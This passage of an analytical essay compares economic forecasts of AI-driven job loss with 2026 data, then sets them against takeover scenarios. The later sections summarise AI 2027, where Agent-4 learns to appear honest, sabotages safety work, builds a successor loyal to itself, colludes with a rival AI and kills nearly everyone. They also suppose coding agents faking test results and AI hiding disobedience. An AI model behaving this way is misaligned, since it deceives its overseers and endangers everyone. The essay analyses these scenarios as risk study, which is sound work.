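Growth could also fall well short of the break-even point. Korinek and colleagues give an example with as much AI use as in the substantial scenario, but 90% of that use replaces workers, no new human tasks appear and little new capital is added. GDP rises by 7.2%, while total pay falls by an amount equal to 4.3% of what GDP would have been. The labour share drops to about 52%, and at that share output would have had to grow by about 15% to keep total pay from falling. Compensating cognitive workers for their losses would take 84% of the economy's gain.

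### Could the model produce a slump?

The model can't produce CitriniResearch's displacement spiral because it leaves out the effect of layoffs on spending. GDP in the model depends on what people and machines can produce, and customers always buy all of it, however many people lose their jobs. The model's growth figures therefore can't count as evidence against the memo.

The economist Alex Imas takes the opposite approach. Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, lets spending alone determine output. Workers in the example spend 90 cents of each extra dollar they receive and owners spend 20 cents. Everyone also does some spending that doesn't depend on income, worth 38 in total. Output is then

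38 / (1 − average share of an extra dollar that people spend)

With a labour share of 60%, people spend an average of 62 cents of each extra dollar, and output is 100. If the labour share drops to 45%, they spend 51.5 cents, and output falls to about 78. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, the same drop in the labour share comes with a boom.

The two models differ over what happens to the money owners don't spend. Imas's basic version has no investment, so that money disappears from the economy. The extreme scenario includes $65 trillion of new capital, and building it would keep many people and factories busy. Imas thinks the economy probably won't shrink, because owners will find new things to buy or invest in and governments will step in. But the pressures that might shrink it could still slow growth.

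In the extreme scenario, any shortfall in growth would reduce workers' total pay. If weak demand kept output to 20% above its level without AI, and the labour share still fell to 45%, total pay would be 10% lower. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy*, reports that Imas and the economist Ben Moll dismiss forecasts of double-digit growth within a decade. Moll thinks explosive growth would require automation to spread faster than ever before, people to keep buying whatever AI makes cheap, enough demand for all the new output, no major AI-related cyber incidents, and AI that improves itself through research. If they are right about growth but the labour share falls anyway, Anthropic's extreme scenario would be too optimistic about pay.

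### Who owns the capital?

The model also leaves out politics. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9% of GDP, roughly what Social Security and Medicare cost together, would restore cognitive workers' income in the extreme scenario and still leave everyone else more than 20% better off. They add that no government has ever made transfers this large in response to a new technology. Nolan reports that Clark told NPR faster growth would bring in enough tax revenue to help displaced workers in ways unimaginable today. That is plausible in this scenario because total pay holds steady while capital income rises sharply, but it would not be true in CitriniResearch's scenario, where federal revenue shrinks.

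Anthropic discusses what governments might do in a separate document, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. If job losses are moderate, it gives priority to better unemployment insurance. If unemployment is unprecedented, it suggests, with less confidence, considering a basic income, public investment funds and ways of giving people shares in companies.

The model also doesn't specify which households own capital. Capital income goes to "capital's owners", who could be a few billionaires or every pensioner in the country. In the extreme scenario, after subtracting the cost of replacing worn-out equipment, owners receive extra income worth about 23% of what GDP would have been without AI. If the richest 1% of American households received 54% of that income, matching their share of listed stocks, they would gain about 12% of GDP, roughly what cognitive workers lose in total. If every household owned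 an equal share, most cognitive workers who kept their jobs would be better off overall.

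## December 2026: the scenarios against jobs, adoption and politics so far

By early December 2026, some of the dates in these scenarios had passed. CitriniResearch's memo includes invented news headlines from October 2026 with figures for share prices, job openings and one software company. In Laine's *A History of the Future*, share prices fall near the end of the year.

A correct figure supports a scenario only if rival forecasts would have missed it. In February, anyone who expected an AI boom would have predicted higher share prices. A collapse in job openings would have been much better evidence for CitriniResearch, because it would have contradicted the optimistic forecasts.

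| Claim for autumn 2026 | Record | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| CitriniResearch: S&P 500 near 8,000 | Record close of 7,823 on 6 October | Nearly right |
| CitriniResearch: fewer than 5.5 million job openings | 7.7 million in October | Wrong |
| CitriniResearch: 1.7 unemployed people per opening | About 0.9 | Wrong |
| CitriniResearch: openings collapse in office work | Finance and professional services led a rise in October | Wrong so far |
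| CitriniResearch: long-term interest rates start to fall | 30-year rate at a 24-year high in October | Wrong so far |
| CitriniResearch: ServiceNow's shares fall 18% after weak contract growth | They fell 26.5% after a forecast of slower growth | Right, but without the predicted layoffs |
| Laine: a market correction near the end of the year | Nasdaq 100 down about 12% by mid-November | Right |

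The index's record close on 6 October, which 24/7 Wall St. reported in *S&P 500 Closes at a Fresh Record* (2026), was 13% above its level just before the memo came out. Reaching 8,000 would have taken a 16% rise. In the memo, shares rise because companies lay off staff and keep the savings. *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) reports that real profits did grow, by 9% in the second quarter alone. CitriniResearch was nearly right about the price, but employers were laying off very few people, so it was wrong about why shares would rise.

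The memo's headline on job openings is ambiguous, because the figures published in October describe August, but the claim is wrong on either reading. *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026) puts the lowest point in December 2025, when 4% of all jobs were unfilled. That is roughly 6.6 million openings, over a million more than in the memo.

The memo's ratio of 1.7 unemployed people per job opening implies about 9.4 million unemployed, or 5.5% of a labour force of roughly 170 million. The actual unemployment rate in October was 4.1%, or about 7 million people.

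Openings in October rose by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services. Total openings rose by only 214,000, so openings in the rest of the economy fell slightly. CitriniResearch had instead expected office openings to collapse while building and health care held up. One month is weak evidence, though, and employers don't fill every opening. Financial companies lost 5,000 jobs in November, according to Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026).

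In the memo, bond investors notice the trouble first. They expect weak spending, and the interest rate on ten-year government debt falls from 4.3% to 3.2% over four months. In the real bond market, by contrast, the rate on 30-year debt reached about 5.71% on 7 October, according to AI, Work and the Economy's *AI, work and the next downturn* (2026), a website where Stella Wilson tracks 29 indicators of AI's effect on jobs and markets. On 1 December, traders saw nearly a 90% chance that the Federal Reserve would raise its rate that month, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026). Central banks raise rates when they think people are spending too much for prices to stay stable, which is nearly the opposite of the weak spending that investors expect in the memo.

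Laine's forecast of a market correction was more accurate. The Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology companies, fell by about 12% between 6 October and mid-November, and investors usually call a fall of 10% a correction. On 1 December the S&P 500 was 5% below its October record and recovering. Laine named only AI-related causes, but high borrowing costs may have mattered more. Technology shares also fall this far fairly often, so the forecast deserves only modest credit.

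### ServiceNow

The memo's best forecast was about ServiceNow, which sells office software. In the invented headline, growth in the value of its new contracts slows from 23% to 14%, it cuts 15% of its staff, and its shares drop 18%. The real company published its results on 28 October, and its shares closed 26.5% lower the next day, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *ServiceNow (NOW) Leads the Session's Decliners With a 26.53% Drop* (2026). *ServiceNow Has Lost About $59 Billion in Value in 14 Trading Days* (Phillips, 2026) reported that the shares had fallen 38% by 17 November.

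CitriniResearch therefore named the right company, month and direction eight months ahead, and if anything was too cautious about the size of the fall.

ServiceNow's business was in much better shape than in the memo. 24/7 Wall St.'s *ServiceNow Q3 2026* (2026) reported revenue of $4.11 billion, 20.5% more than a year earlier. A supplier that had to give 30% discounts while losing 15% of its users would not grow that fast, even with help from acquisitions. Profit margins fell, but mainly because of the cost of those acquisitions.

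Moadel (2026) explained in *ServiceNow Tumbles 19% as Slower Contract Growth Overshadows Raised AI Target* that investors were worried about future contracts. ServiceNow expected growth in its contracted revenue to slow from 20.5% to 18.5%, according to TMTPost's Chinese news report *ServiceNow绩后重挫超24%，拖累美股AI应用软件股下跌*. A drop of two percentage points is substantial for this figure, which moves slowly because it is a running total of contracts already signed. A supplier with $100 million under contract that adds $18.5 million in a year instead of $20.5 million has won about a tenth less new business.

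It is less clear that AI caused the slowdown. ServiceNow raised its 2026 target for new AI contracts to $1.7 billion a year, about a tenth of its revenue. Many customers seem to be buying AI from ServiceNow, whereas in the memo they use AI to replace it or demand a discount. Neither 24/7 Wall St. nor TMTPost reported a 15% staff cut, and without job losses the software industry's troubles can't start a displacement spiral.

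Still, investors had become very nervous about software companies. On 1 December, Rubrik's shares fell more than 13% and Okta's nearly 5%, although both companies had reported better results than analysts expected. Their forecasts, like ServiceNow's, disappointed investors. Those who remembered the memo may also have been quick to treat a small slowdown as the start of a large one.

### Few layoffs and few new jobs

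American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, although economists had expected them to add about 90,000. The Labor Department also lowered its earlier figures for September and October by 78,000 jobs, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Yet the unemployment rate fell to 4%, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026).

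The unemployment rate can fall while jobs disappear, because it counts people without jobs as unemployed only if they are looking for work. The labour force shrank by 178,000 in November. A tenth of a percentage point is about 170,000 people, so if most of those who left had been unemployed, their departure would explain the whole fall in the rate.

Low immigration explains much of the slow job growth. The economist Dean Baker told Xinhua that employers had added an average of 47,000 jobs a month over three months, and that with almost no net immigration this is enough to keep unemployment steady. A few years ago the same number would have looked alarming. Blaming AI for the whole difference between job growth in 2026 and in earlier years therefore overstates its effect.

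The new jobs are also concentrated in health care and social assistance, which supplied 107% of net job growth between August 2024 and August 2026, according to AI, Work and the Economy. The figure exceeds 100% because the rest of the economy lost jobs, with private employers adding only 1,000 and government losing 92,000.

This looks a little like the World Economic Forum's Age of Displacement, in which laid-off workers crowd into care, but an ageing population needs more carers whether or not office jobs are being lost. High interest rates hold back hiring in other industries, and the federal government cut staff for political reasons. The website's count of office jobs was flat over the latest year, even though the economy grew.

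Employers laid off 1% of workers in October, which Irwin describes as near the historic low, and hired at a rate of 3.4%. Only 2.1% of workers quit, a sign that people doubt they could find something better. New claims for unemployment benefit stood at 200,000 in early October, according to Wilson's website. In the memo they reach 487,000 in the third quarter of 2027, so they would have to more than double within a year.

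This most closely resembles Laine's scenario for the late 2020s, in which companies keep their existing staff but stop hiring newcomers. The first stage of pyramid replacement looks the same. So does an ordinary period of high interest rates and uncertain trade policy, when companies avoid both hiring and firing until they know more, and this makes the scenarios harder to test.

HSBC is one exception. The website lists an October *Financial Times* report that the bank would cut about 70% of its wealth advisers in Britain as part of a push into AI. The cuts would test Lichtenberg's objection to the memo, which was that people want human contact from a financial adviser.

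### McCrory's comparison

In July 2026, Peter McCrory of Anthropic looked for AI's effect more directly. He used official unemployment data to compare workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people use Claude to automate with workers whose jobs contain few. He found that the more exposed group had not fared worse (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*).

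Comparing workers exposed to AI with everyone else is much better than watching the national unemployment rate, because most other influences affect both groups. Suppose unemployment rises from 3% to 3.5% among exposed workers and from 5% to 5.5% among everyone else. A shared influence, such as higher interest rates, probably explains both increases. If the rate among exposed workers instead rises to 4.5%, AI is an obvious possible cause of the extra percentage point.

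A gap between exposed jobs and other jobs would not prove that AI caused it, because the two groups differ in many other ways. For example, technology companies hired too many people after the pandemic, and later cuts would look like an effect of AI. These differences can also hide a real effect. If office work would otherwise have been booming, AI could destroy jobs there and the two groups would still look alike.

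The comparison also misses several kinds of people who matter in the scenarios. Official statistics classify unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who has never had a job belongs to neither group. People who give up looking for work are no longer counted as unemployed, and the product manager in CitriniResearch's scenario counts as employed once she drives for Uber.

Comparing unemployment between groups of workers could also miss a strong displacement spiral. If laid-off office workers stop going to restaurants, waiters lose their jobs, and unemployment rises in both groups. The gap between them might then stay small while the economy got much worse. The national unemployment rate would rise in that case, but it fell from 4.2% in June to 4% in November.

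McCrory's result is therefore good evidence that AI had not caused mass unemployment among office workers by mid-2026, but weak evidence about 2028. Korinek and colleagues, who include McCrory, estimated that AI was involved in only 1.4% of the economy's work in mid-2026. If half of that use replaced workers, it would account for about 0.7% of all work, or a little over 1% of the work that managers, professionals and office staff do. Most of the people affected could find other jobs, and the rest would be hard to detect in a survey.

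Dario Amodei, McCrory's chief executive, was much more pessimistic in May 2025, when he said AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. The one-year mark passed in May 2026, and the five-year mark is in May 2030. McCrory doesn't expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably by the summer of 2027. The memo's scenario puts the economy in recession by then, so one of these two forecasts will soon be clearly wrong. Alap Shah's smaller forecast, that companies would cut 5% of white-collar workers in 18 months, runs to August 2027.

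### A record low labour share

The labour share has moved much more than unemployment. It fell from 53.7% in the first quarter of 2026 to 52.8% in the second, the lowest since records began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. It was 63.9% in early 2000.

In December, Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reported a lower number from the Commerce Department. On that measure, 2026 could be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half of national income. Common Dreams' *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP* (2026) also treated it as a historic break. The Commerce Department's figure is three percentage points below the Bureau of Labor Statistics' because the two are calculated differently, not because workers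 lost that much in one quarter. The Commerce Department divides employees' pay and benefits by the income of the whole economy. The Bureau of Labor Statistics covers businesses outside farming and counts part of self-employed people's earnings as pay, so its figure is higher.

The Bureau's own measure of the labour share probably fell again in the third quarter. The labour share equals labour cost per unit of output divided by the price of that output. Labour cost per unit fell at an annual rate of 0.7%, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). If businesses raised prices at an annual rate of 3%, the labour share would have fallen to about 52.3%.

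Wilson's website gives the official measure of the labour share as an index, which fell from 96.7 to 93.4 in the latest year, or by about 1.9 points of national income. That is nearly as fast as in the CitriniResearch memo, where the share falls ten points in four years, or 2.5 a year, so this is one of the memo's more accurate numbers.

AI replacing workers can't explain most of the fall in the labour share. In the model of Korinek and colleagues, AI that does 1.4% of all work lowers the labour share by at most about 1.4% of its value, or less than 0.8 percentage points, even if every use replaces a person and no new tasks appear. That figure includes all AI adoption up to mid-2026, some of which happened before the latest year. If half of AI use replaces people, the effect is below 0.4 percentage points.

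In *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026), Gregory Daco, chief economist of the consultancy EY-Parthenon, attributes the productivity gains behind the fall in that share to a decade of conventional automation, tighter cost control after companies overhired in the pandemic, and investment in equipment. He thinks AI has so far added only to the concentration of profits in large companies. Michael Feroli of JPMorgan, whom Axios quotes, finds that the return on capital jumped after the pandemic and stayed at the higher level. The rise began too early for AI to be the original cause.

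The AI boom could still be lowering the labour share without replacing anybody. If an economy with $60 of pay and $40 of income for owners gains a very profitable chip company that pays $0.50 in wages and earns $2 for its shareholders, the labour share drops from 60% to 59%, although every existing worker earns what they did before. The fall alone therefore doesn't show whether workers were hurt. By Daco's account, it hurt them a little at most in the second quarter. Pay rose 2.6%, which after inflation was "flat to slight contraction", and he blamed oil prices for much of that inflation.

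Real wages also shrink for most of 2026 in CitriniResearch's memo, but because office workers lose bargaining power rather than because oil is expensive. The two causes call for different remedies.

Spending on AI has also done less for American workers than its size suggests. Net imports of the large computers used for AI reached an annual rate of $450 billion in the summer, up from about $50 billion a year until 2023. When a company buys an imported computer, investment rises in the national accounts, but the same amount is subtracted as an import, so American GDP doesn't change. The spending supports jobs in the countries that make the computers. Wilson's website shows South Korean exports up 71%, and CitriniResearch predicted that Korea and Taiwan would prosper.

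### What AI can do and what firms use it for

AI itself has improved about as fast as anyone in this debate predicted. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on open mathematical problems, all from an internal model. Lean, a computer program that verifies proofs line by line, had checked the main result in 185 of them.

AI can advance in mathematics while the job market stays quiet. A machine can check a proof, a wrong proof does little damage, and nobody has to reorganise a department to use one. An insurer that wants AI to settle claims must connect it to old records, decide who is responsible for its mistakes, and find out how often it makes them, and better models shorten only some of this work.

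A job also consists of many tasks, and as long as AI can't do one of the necessary ones, someone has to be employed to do it. McCrory found no occupation in the Labor Department's database for which Claude handles every task. McCrory also found that people with more expertise got better results from Claude and recovered better from its errors.

Some people may still lose their jobs. In May 2026, Amodei described a worker who has 90% of a job automated, spends all day on the other 10%, and gets ten times as much done. An employer with 100 such workers can keep them all if demand for its product grows tenfold, but needs only 30 if demand triples. Cheaper software might well attract ten times as many users, but a company probably wouldn't file ten times as many tax returns.

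Progress on the last few tasks in a job could therefore matter far more than progress on the first ones. While AI does 90% of a job, improving it makes each worker more productive, but once it can do 100%, the employer no longer needs the worker. A calm labour market in 2026 could be followed by a long delay or a fairly sudden change, depending on how hard the remaining tasks are to automate.

The memo's timetable still requires AI use to grow very quickly. For the labour share to fall from 52.8% to 46% by mid-2028, AI would have to be involved in roughly 27% of all work, assuming that half of AI use replaces workers and no new human tasks appear. Starting from 1.4%, AI's share of work would have to grow more than fourfold each year for two years, compared with 2.4-fold a year in the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues.

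### Politics at 4% unemployment

The Democrats won control of Congress in the November midterm elections and take over in January 2027. Voters had lived with high inflation for about five years. The experts Xinhua interviewed after the November jobs report talked mainly about familiar remedies. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution expected Democrats to propose job-creation incentives and more education and training. Clay Ramsay of the University of Maryland thought they should make prices more predictable, especially for imported parts, so that employers would be less afraid to hire.

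These proposals suit an economy in which people lack the right skills or employers lack confidence, but they would help much less if machines could do the work more cheaply than any trained person.

In June 2026, Amodei said that the technology might inherently cause large and lasting job losses. He called for a universal basic income and wage insurance, which replaces part of the lost pay when someone has to take a lower-paid job. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a public AI wealth fund. An AI safety law that requires companies to test their models for dangerous abilities may prevent a disaster, but unlike these measures, it wouldn't give displaced workers any income or a share in the companies.

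Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, and Kevin Warsh, who actually chairs the Federal Reserve, have the most influence over economic policy, and both predict that AI will bring a productivity boom that lowers inflation. Roytburg describes them as hopeful enough to set aside worries about a national debt of $40 trillion. The falling labour share makes that debt harder to manage. Taxes on labour supply about two thirds of federal revenue, and the labour share fell by about 3.4% of its value in a year. That costs the government around 2% of its revenue compared with a steady share, before counting any extra tax on profits.

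CitriniResearch's forecast of deadlock hasn't been properly tested, because there has been no crash for Congress to respond to. The election made deadlock somewhat more likely, since a Republican president will face a Democratic Congress until at least January 2029. That period includes every date in the memo from 2027 onwards. A new tax on AI would need the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses.

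The parties also shared power when Congress passed relief in 2020, but the falling labour share puts much less pressure on them than the pandemic did. Workers notice a layoff or a higher petrol bill, but hardly anyone notices when two percentage points of national income move from pay to profits in a year. So far, events look most like the slow crisis that Linas feared, though other causes have contributed more to it than AI has.

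## How the premises differ from those of AI takeover scenarios

America's calm labour market in late 2026 is weak evidence against *AI 2027*, because the decisive events in that scenario happen inside one company while most people still have their jobs.

OpenBrain, an invented firm that stands for whichever American AI developer is in the lead, uses its models mainly to speed up its own research. In March 2027 it runs 200,000 copies of a system called Agent-3, which together match 50,000 of the best human programmers working at thirty times normal speed. Agent-4 follows in September, and OpenBrain then makes a year of ordinary progress every week. China has stolen an earlier model, and the leading Chinese company is about two months behind.

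Agent-4 has goals of its own. OpenBrain trained it mainly to succeed at difficult tasks and could reward honesty only where someone could check the answer, so it learned to appear honest. Agent-3, which OpenBrain uses to test Agent-4, finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves some of their safety work, as if the unaltered copies had been sabotaging it. OpenBrain's safety researchers write a memo about this and other warning signs, and in October a whistleblower gives it to the New York Times. A new committee of executives and officials must then decide whether to stop using Agent-4.

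In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to be loyal to Agent-4 instead of OpenBrain. Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to American officials and later agrees with China's AI on a joint replacement, which secretly serves the two AIs rather than the two countries. In mid-2030 the replacement kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the slowdown ending, the committee goes back to an older model whose reasoning people can read. Researchers use it to find training methods that work, which eventually lead to a superintelligence that obeys the committee.

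### Why jobs stay in the background

The AI Futures Project does describe the economy, usually a paragraph at a time. In late 2026, AI has taken some jobs and created others, junior software engineers are struggling, and 10,000 people protest in Washington. Share prices rise 30% that year. (The real S&P 500 peaked in October only 13% above its late-February level, so this looks too optimistic.)

OpenBrain releases a cheap version of Agent-3 in July 2027, and companies almost stop hiring programmers. By then 60% of Americans disapprove of OpenBrain and 25% approve. The White House offers job training and unemployment insurance, points to the booming stock market, and turns its attention back to China.

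Both endings contain nearly the same passage about 2028, in which people are losing their jobs but AI systems in the government manage the change so well that people are "happy to be replaced". Growth and tax revenue soar, and politicians become unusually generous. These AI systems are plotting against humanity in the race ending and loyal in the slowdown ending, so the public cannot tell from good economic management which ending they are in. By late 2029 in the AI Futures Project's race ending, the Dow Jones index has passed one million and most people either pretend to do their old jobs or live on a luxurious basic income, but they die the following year.

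The slowdown ending is much closer to an economy-centred scenario. By 2029 everyone has enough to live on, but people who made the right AI investments are far richer than the rest, and even they rank below the "tiny circle" that controls the AIs. Nearly all government revenue will soon come from AI companies, much as a poor country with giant oil fields gets its revenue from oil. Here the AI Futures Project refers readers to *The Intelligence Curse*, in which Drago and Laine's worries start from roughly the situation this ending reaches.

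Jobs matter little to the plot of AI 2027 partly because OpenBrain keeps its best systems to itself. In May 2027, officials worried about an economic crisis are reassured that it hasn't released even Agent-2. The committee votes only three months after the cheap model's release, too soon for most companies to have reorganised. After that, superintelligence solves the problem. By May 2028 in the slowdown ending, both American parties have promised a basic income to anyone who loses a job. In CitriniResearch's memo, Congress has still passed neither of its two bills a month later.

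### Plan A

In July 2025, the AI Futures Project added a year and a half to its median forecast for an AI that can do all of a leading company's programming. In the group's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if nobody intervened. Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the group, expects faster progress. In a podcast interview, he gave a median of the end of 2028 for the full automation of AI research (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026).

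The AI Futures Project also describes the slowdown ending more darkly than before, though the events in it haven't changed. In a 2025 footnote, the group predicted that most people in that ending would do very well in the long run. On the front page of its new scenario, it sums up the earlier forecast as "either extinction or irreversible concentration of power", the second of which refers to the slowdown ending.

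The new scenario centres on Plan A, a recommendation rather than a forecast. In 2029 the United States and China agree to account for nearly all advanced chips, inspect each other's data centres and publish their AI research. AI then improves within agreed limits until 2035, when it matches the best human experts in every field. It stays at that level for several years while researchers work out how to make it trustworthy. Axios' *First look* (2026) lists massive job loss and concentrated power alongside loss of control among the problems that a slower pace would ease.

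This slowdown would still be the fastest economic change in history. According to Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, output grows about 50% in 2032 alone. AI and robots do about 20% of all work, measured by its value, in 2032, and about 85% three years later. The employment rate falls from 52% in 2033 to 17% in 2038. Rodriguez and Cox give a lower figure, with 8% of Americans in work by 2036–37. (The group keeps revising the scenario, which may explain the difference.)

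The government charges for permits to run AI chips and robots, and shares most of the money among American adults. In Hamamoto's account, each adult gets $45,000 in 2032 and about $1 million in 2035. The United States has about 270 million adults, so the 2032 payment would cost $12 trillion, roughly 40% of today's economy, and the 2035 payment would cost almost nine times today's economy. This would require growth far faster than any large economy has ever achieved, and far faster than even Anthropic's extreme scenario. People outside the United States receive an average of $9,000 in 2035, less than 1% of the American payment, which the scenario describes as a concession to political reality.

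Investors could escape a national tax on capital by moving to the rival power, but they can't escape permit fees that way, because America and China limit computing together. But Plan A also turns the United States into the kind of country Drago and Laine fear, where the state gets its revenue from AI and has little need for its citizens' work. Both plans call for spreading AI widely. Drago and Laine want tools that keep people employed, while Plan A lets dozens of rival developers catch up with the leaders and accepts that most jobs will disappear.

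Plan A protects citizens by ensuring that no single company controls the best AI and that outsiders can check what values each developer gives its models. In the version told in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), AI systems that researchers have learned to trust take control of the nuclear weapons around 2040 and would refuse to help anyone stage a coup, while politicians keep control of everyday policy. People who can no longer go on strike would then rely on machines that refuse illegal orders, so solving alignment would protect them from their own leaders as well as from AI.

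### The premises side by side

The table compares the two endings of *AI 2027* and Plan A with the main economy-centred works and with *Gradual Disempowerment*.

| Work | What has to move fast | Who ends up with power | What governments do | Whom the AI obeys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending | AI research in one company | The AI | Race China, mostly in secret | Nobody, though it pretends |
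| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | AI research in one company | A committee of 10 to 20 people | Take partial control of the company | The committee |
| Plan A | Robots and AI use in the 2030s | Governments and dozens of developers | Agree to slow down | Its operators, under heavy guard |
| *A History of the Future* | Robots, while offices change slowly | National leaders and local elites | Protect jobs and license robot owners | Its owners |
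| *The Intelligence Curse* | Replacement of staff, firm by firm | Governments and AI companies | Neglect people they don't need | Its owners |
| CitriniResearch's memo | Use of AI by companies and shoppers | Owners of AI and computing | Argue until it is too late | Its users |
| *Gradual Disempowerment* | Replacement of people throughout society | Increasingly, AI systems | Come to depend on AI themselves | Its users, at least at first |

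### Fast laboratories and slow offices

*AI 2027* requires rapid change at only one organisation, OpenBrain, whose staff build AI for a living, are eager to use it and already work digitally. The displacement spiral in CitriniResearch's memo requires companies of every kind to reorganise within about two years, including those with old records and cautious lawyers. Evidence that companies were adopting AI slowly in 2026 is therefore strong evidence against the memo's dates, but it barely weakens the case for a takeover that starts in a laboratory.

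A finding that AI researchers speed up progress less than *AI 2027* assumes would be better evidence against it. The scenario already includes a bottleneck. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4 at about 50 times human speed, the equivalent of 15 million researchers, but progress is only about 50 times faster because the copies have to wait for chips to run their experiments. The real bottleneck could slow progress more. According to Windfall Trust's *The AI labs measure how AI impacts work and suggest solutions*, critics of Plan A dispute its assumptions about both diffusion and the returns to automated research.

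A takeover also needs machines outside the laboratory, because an AI that killed everyone while people still ran the power stations would soon lose its electricity. In the race ending, factories are making a million robots a month, or 12 million a year, by the end of 2028. The AI Futures Project estimates that a tenth of America's car factories could be converted to make 100,000 a month, so making a million would take the equivalent of all of them. Countries converted their car plants for the Second World War, and in this scenario superintelligent AI directs the work. In Laine's scenario, manufacturers ship 40 million robots, but not until 2033.

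If robots took that long, a hostile AI would have to wait. The delay would help people only if they used it to discover what the AI was planning. In the race ending, they instead trust the AI more with every week that passes without trouble.

### Owning AI and commanding it

Trammell and Patel worry about who will own the capital. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, it matters more who can give the AI orders. That authority belongs to a committee of five to ten executives and five to ten officials, including the president. Its formal orders override those of individual project leaders, and members can read one another's conversations with the AI, which makes it hard for one member to use the AI against the rest. The 2028 election is fair because the committee chooses to give both parties equal access to the AI's campaign advice, partly on principle and partly because someone might expose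 the members if they didn't.

Shareholders depend on courts and police to protect their fortunes, but a committee with a robot army doesn't, so taxing wealth would do little to limit the committee's power. A ban on secret loyalties in AI might limit that power, but it wouldn't support people who lose their income. In the race ending, even the committee loses control, and everything people own becomes worthless, including the new trillionaires' shares.

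Power can also become concentrated without superintelligence. *The future of AI*, a set of scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) in Brussels, treats the speed of automated research and the centralisation of AI as separate variables. In its "Big AI" scenario, AI agents still need human oversight, but a few companies come to dominate. In one version, they are so firmly in control that governments can't challenge them. This resembles the first part of Carvalho's catastrophe, and it requires neither an AI with its own goals nor a sudden jump in research.

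### Secrecy, deadlock and neglect

Few people in *AI 2027* know enough to object in time. The public first hears of Agent-4 through a leak in October 2027, a month after OpenBrain built it. Those who do know fear that a pause would give China the lead. In CitriniResearch's memo, by contrast, everyone can see the unemployment figures, but the parties still can't agree. Laine's politicians do act, but many of their laws create pointless jobs or protect people with local connections. The leaders in *The Intelligence Curse* could help but would gain nothing by it.

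These failures need different remedies. Whistleblower protections might have brought out the evidence about Agent-4 earlier, but they wouldn't help a Congress that already knows about the problem. A law that automatically raised benefits once unemployment passed 7% would bypass the deadlock in the memo. It would do nothing in *AI 2027*, where the dangerous decisions come before mass unemployment.

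In *After Work*, the British entrepreneur Piers Linney describes a scenario that runs to 2040. A software agent clears a backlog of customer queries one night in December 2025, and automation spreads from offices to warehouses and hospitals. Something close to AGI arrives in 2028 or 2029. The scenario has two possible endings, and Linney writes that "political execution, not technical possibility" decides between them. On the Reforged Path, leaders redesign incomes, ownership and education at a speed that only wars have required before. On the Fractured Path, they delay these changes, and wealth becomes concentrated among the owners of automated systems.

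Both endings of *AI 2027* include a basic income and differ in whether the AI is loyal, whereas Linney's endings have much the same technology and differ in whether people get an income and a share in the machines. Linney also has less faith than Laine in rules requiring a human in the loop. These rules shape American office life for years in Laine's *A History of the Future*, but in Linney's *After Work* companies move the work abroad until regulators give in. Linney's timetable looks too fast, since it has most large organisations starting their reports, reconciliations and basic analysis with AI by autumn 2026. But his endings don't depend on that date, because leaders could delay just as easily in 2035.

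### If the AI stops obeying

Most economy-centred works assume that AI does what somebody wants, and few defend the assumption. Laine does make solving alignment part of the plot. A study by RAND, an American research institute, states the assumption more openly than most. In its model, annual growth averages 3.8 percentage points higher with fully autonomous AI than with AI that only assists people. RAND calls this an upper bound because it assumes safe and aligned AI, which nobody has yet shown to be possible.

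If the AIs in these scenarios were disobedient, the outcome would depend a good deal on whether anyone noticed. If households sometimes caught shopping agents buying things they didn't want, and companies caught coding agents faking test results, both would use agents less and diffusion would slow. That might save many jobs, because slow diffusion alone would prevent most of the fall in the labour share in Anthropic's extreme scenario, and it would also weaken CitriniResearch's displacement spiral.

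Hidden disobedience would change little at first, because a system waiting for a chance to disobey would do its work well. The events in the memo could unfold as written until June 2028, with something much worse following the mortgage crisis. *A History of the Future* would change more. For example, the Chinese leaders could not keep their promise to keep a billion Han alive if the robots stopped taking orders from them. In *The Intelligence Curse*, companies would still replace their staff, but the powerful would end up as helpless as everyone else. Drago and Laine's proposal to give everybody AI agents, which is part of their remedy, would also become dangerous. Trammell and Patel's tax on capital would be useless unless AI systems continued to respect human laws and property.

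In *AI 2027*, the economic problem returns if alignment works and the takeover is avoided. In this slowdown ending, people argue about ownership, basic income and the power of a small elite.

### Losing control without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment*, which Kulveit and colleagues published in January 2025, links the two families of scenarios. They argue that the economy and the state have served people reasonably well partly because both depend on people's work, taxes and spending. Culture depends on people too, since ideas spread only if people repeat them. As AI takes over more of the work, all three depend less on people, and people find it harder to control them deliberately through votes and purchases.

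A pension fund might let an AI system choose its investments because the system earned 8% a year and the human managers earned 6%. The trustees could still overrule it, but returns would tend to fall when they did, and savers would move their money to funds whose trustees interfered less. After a few years the trustees would approve whatever the system recommended, even though nobody had seized control of the fund and the AI had done exactly what they asked.

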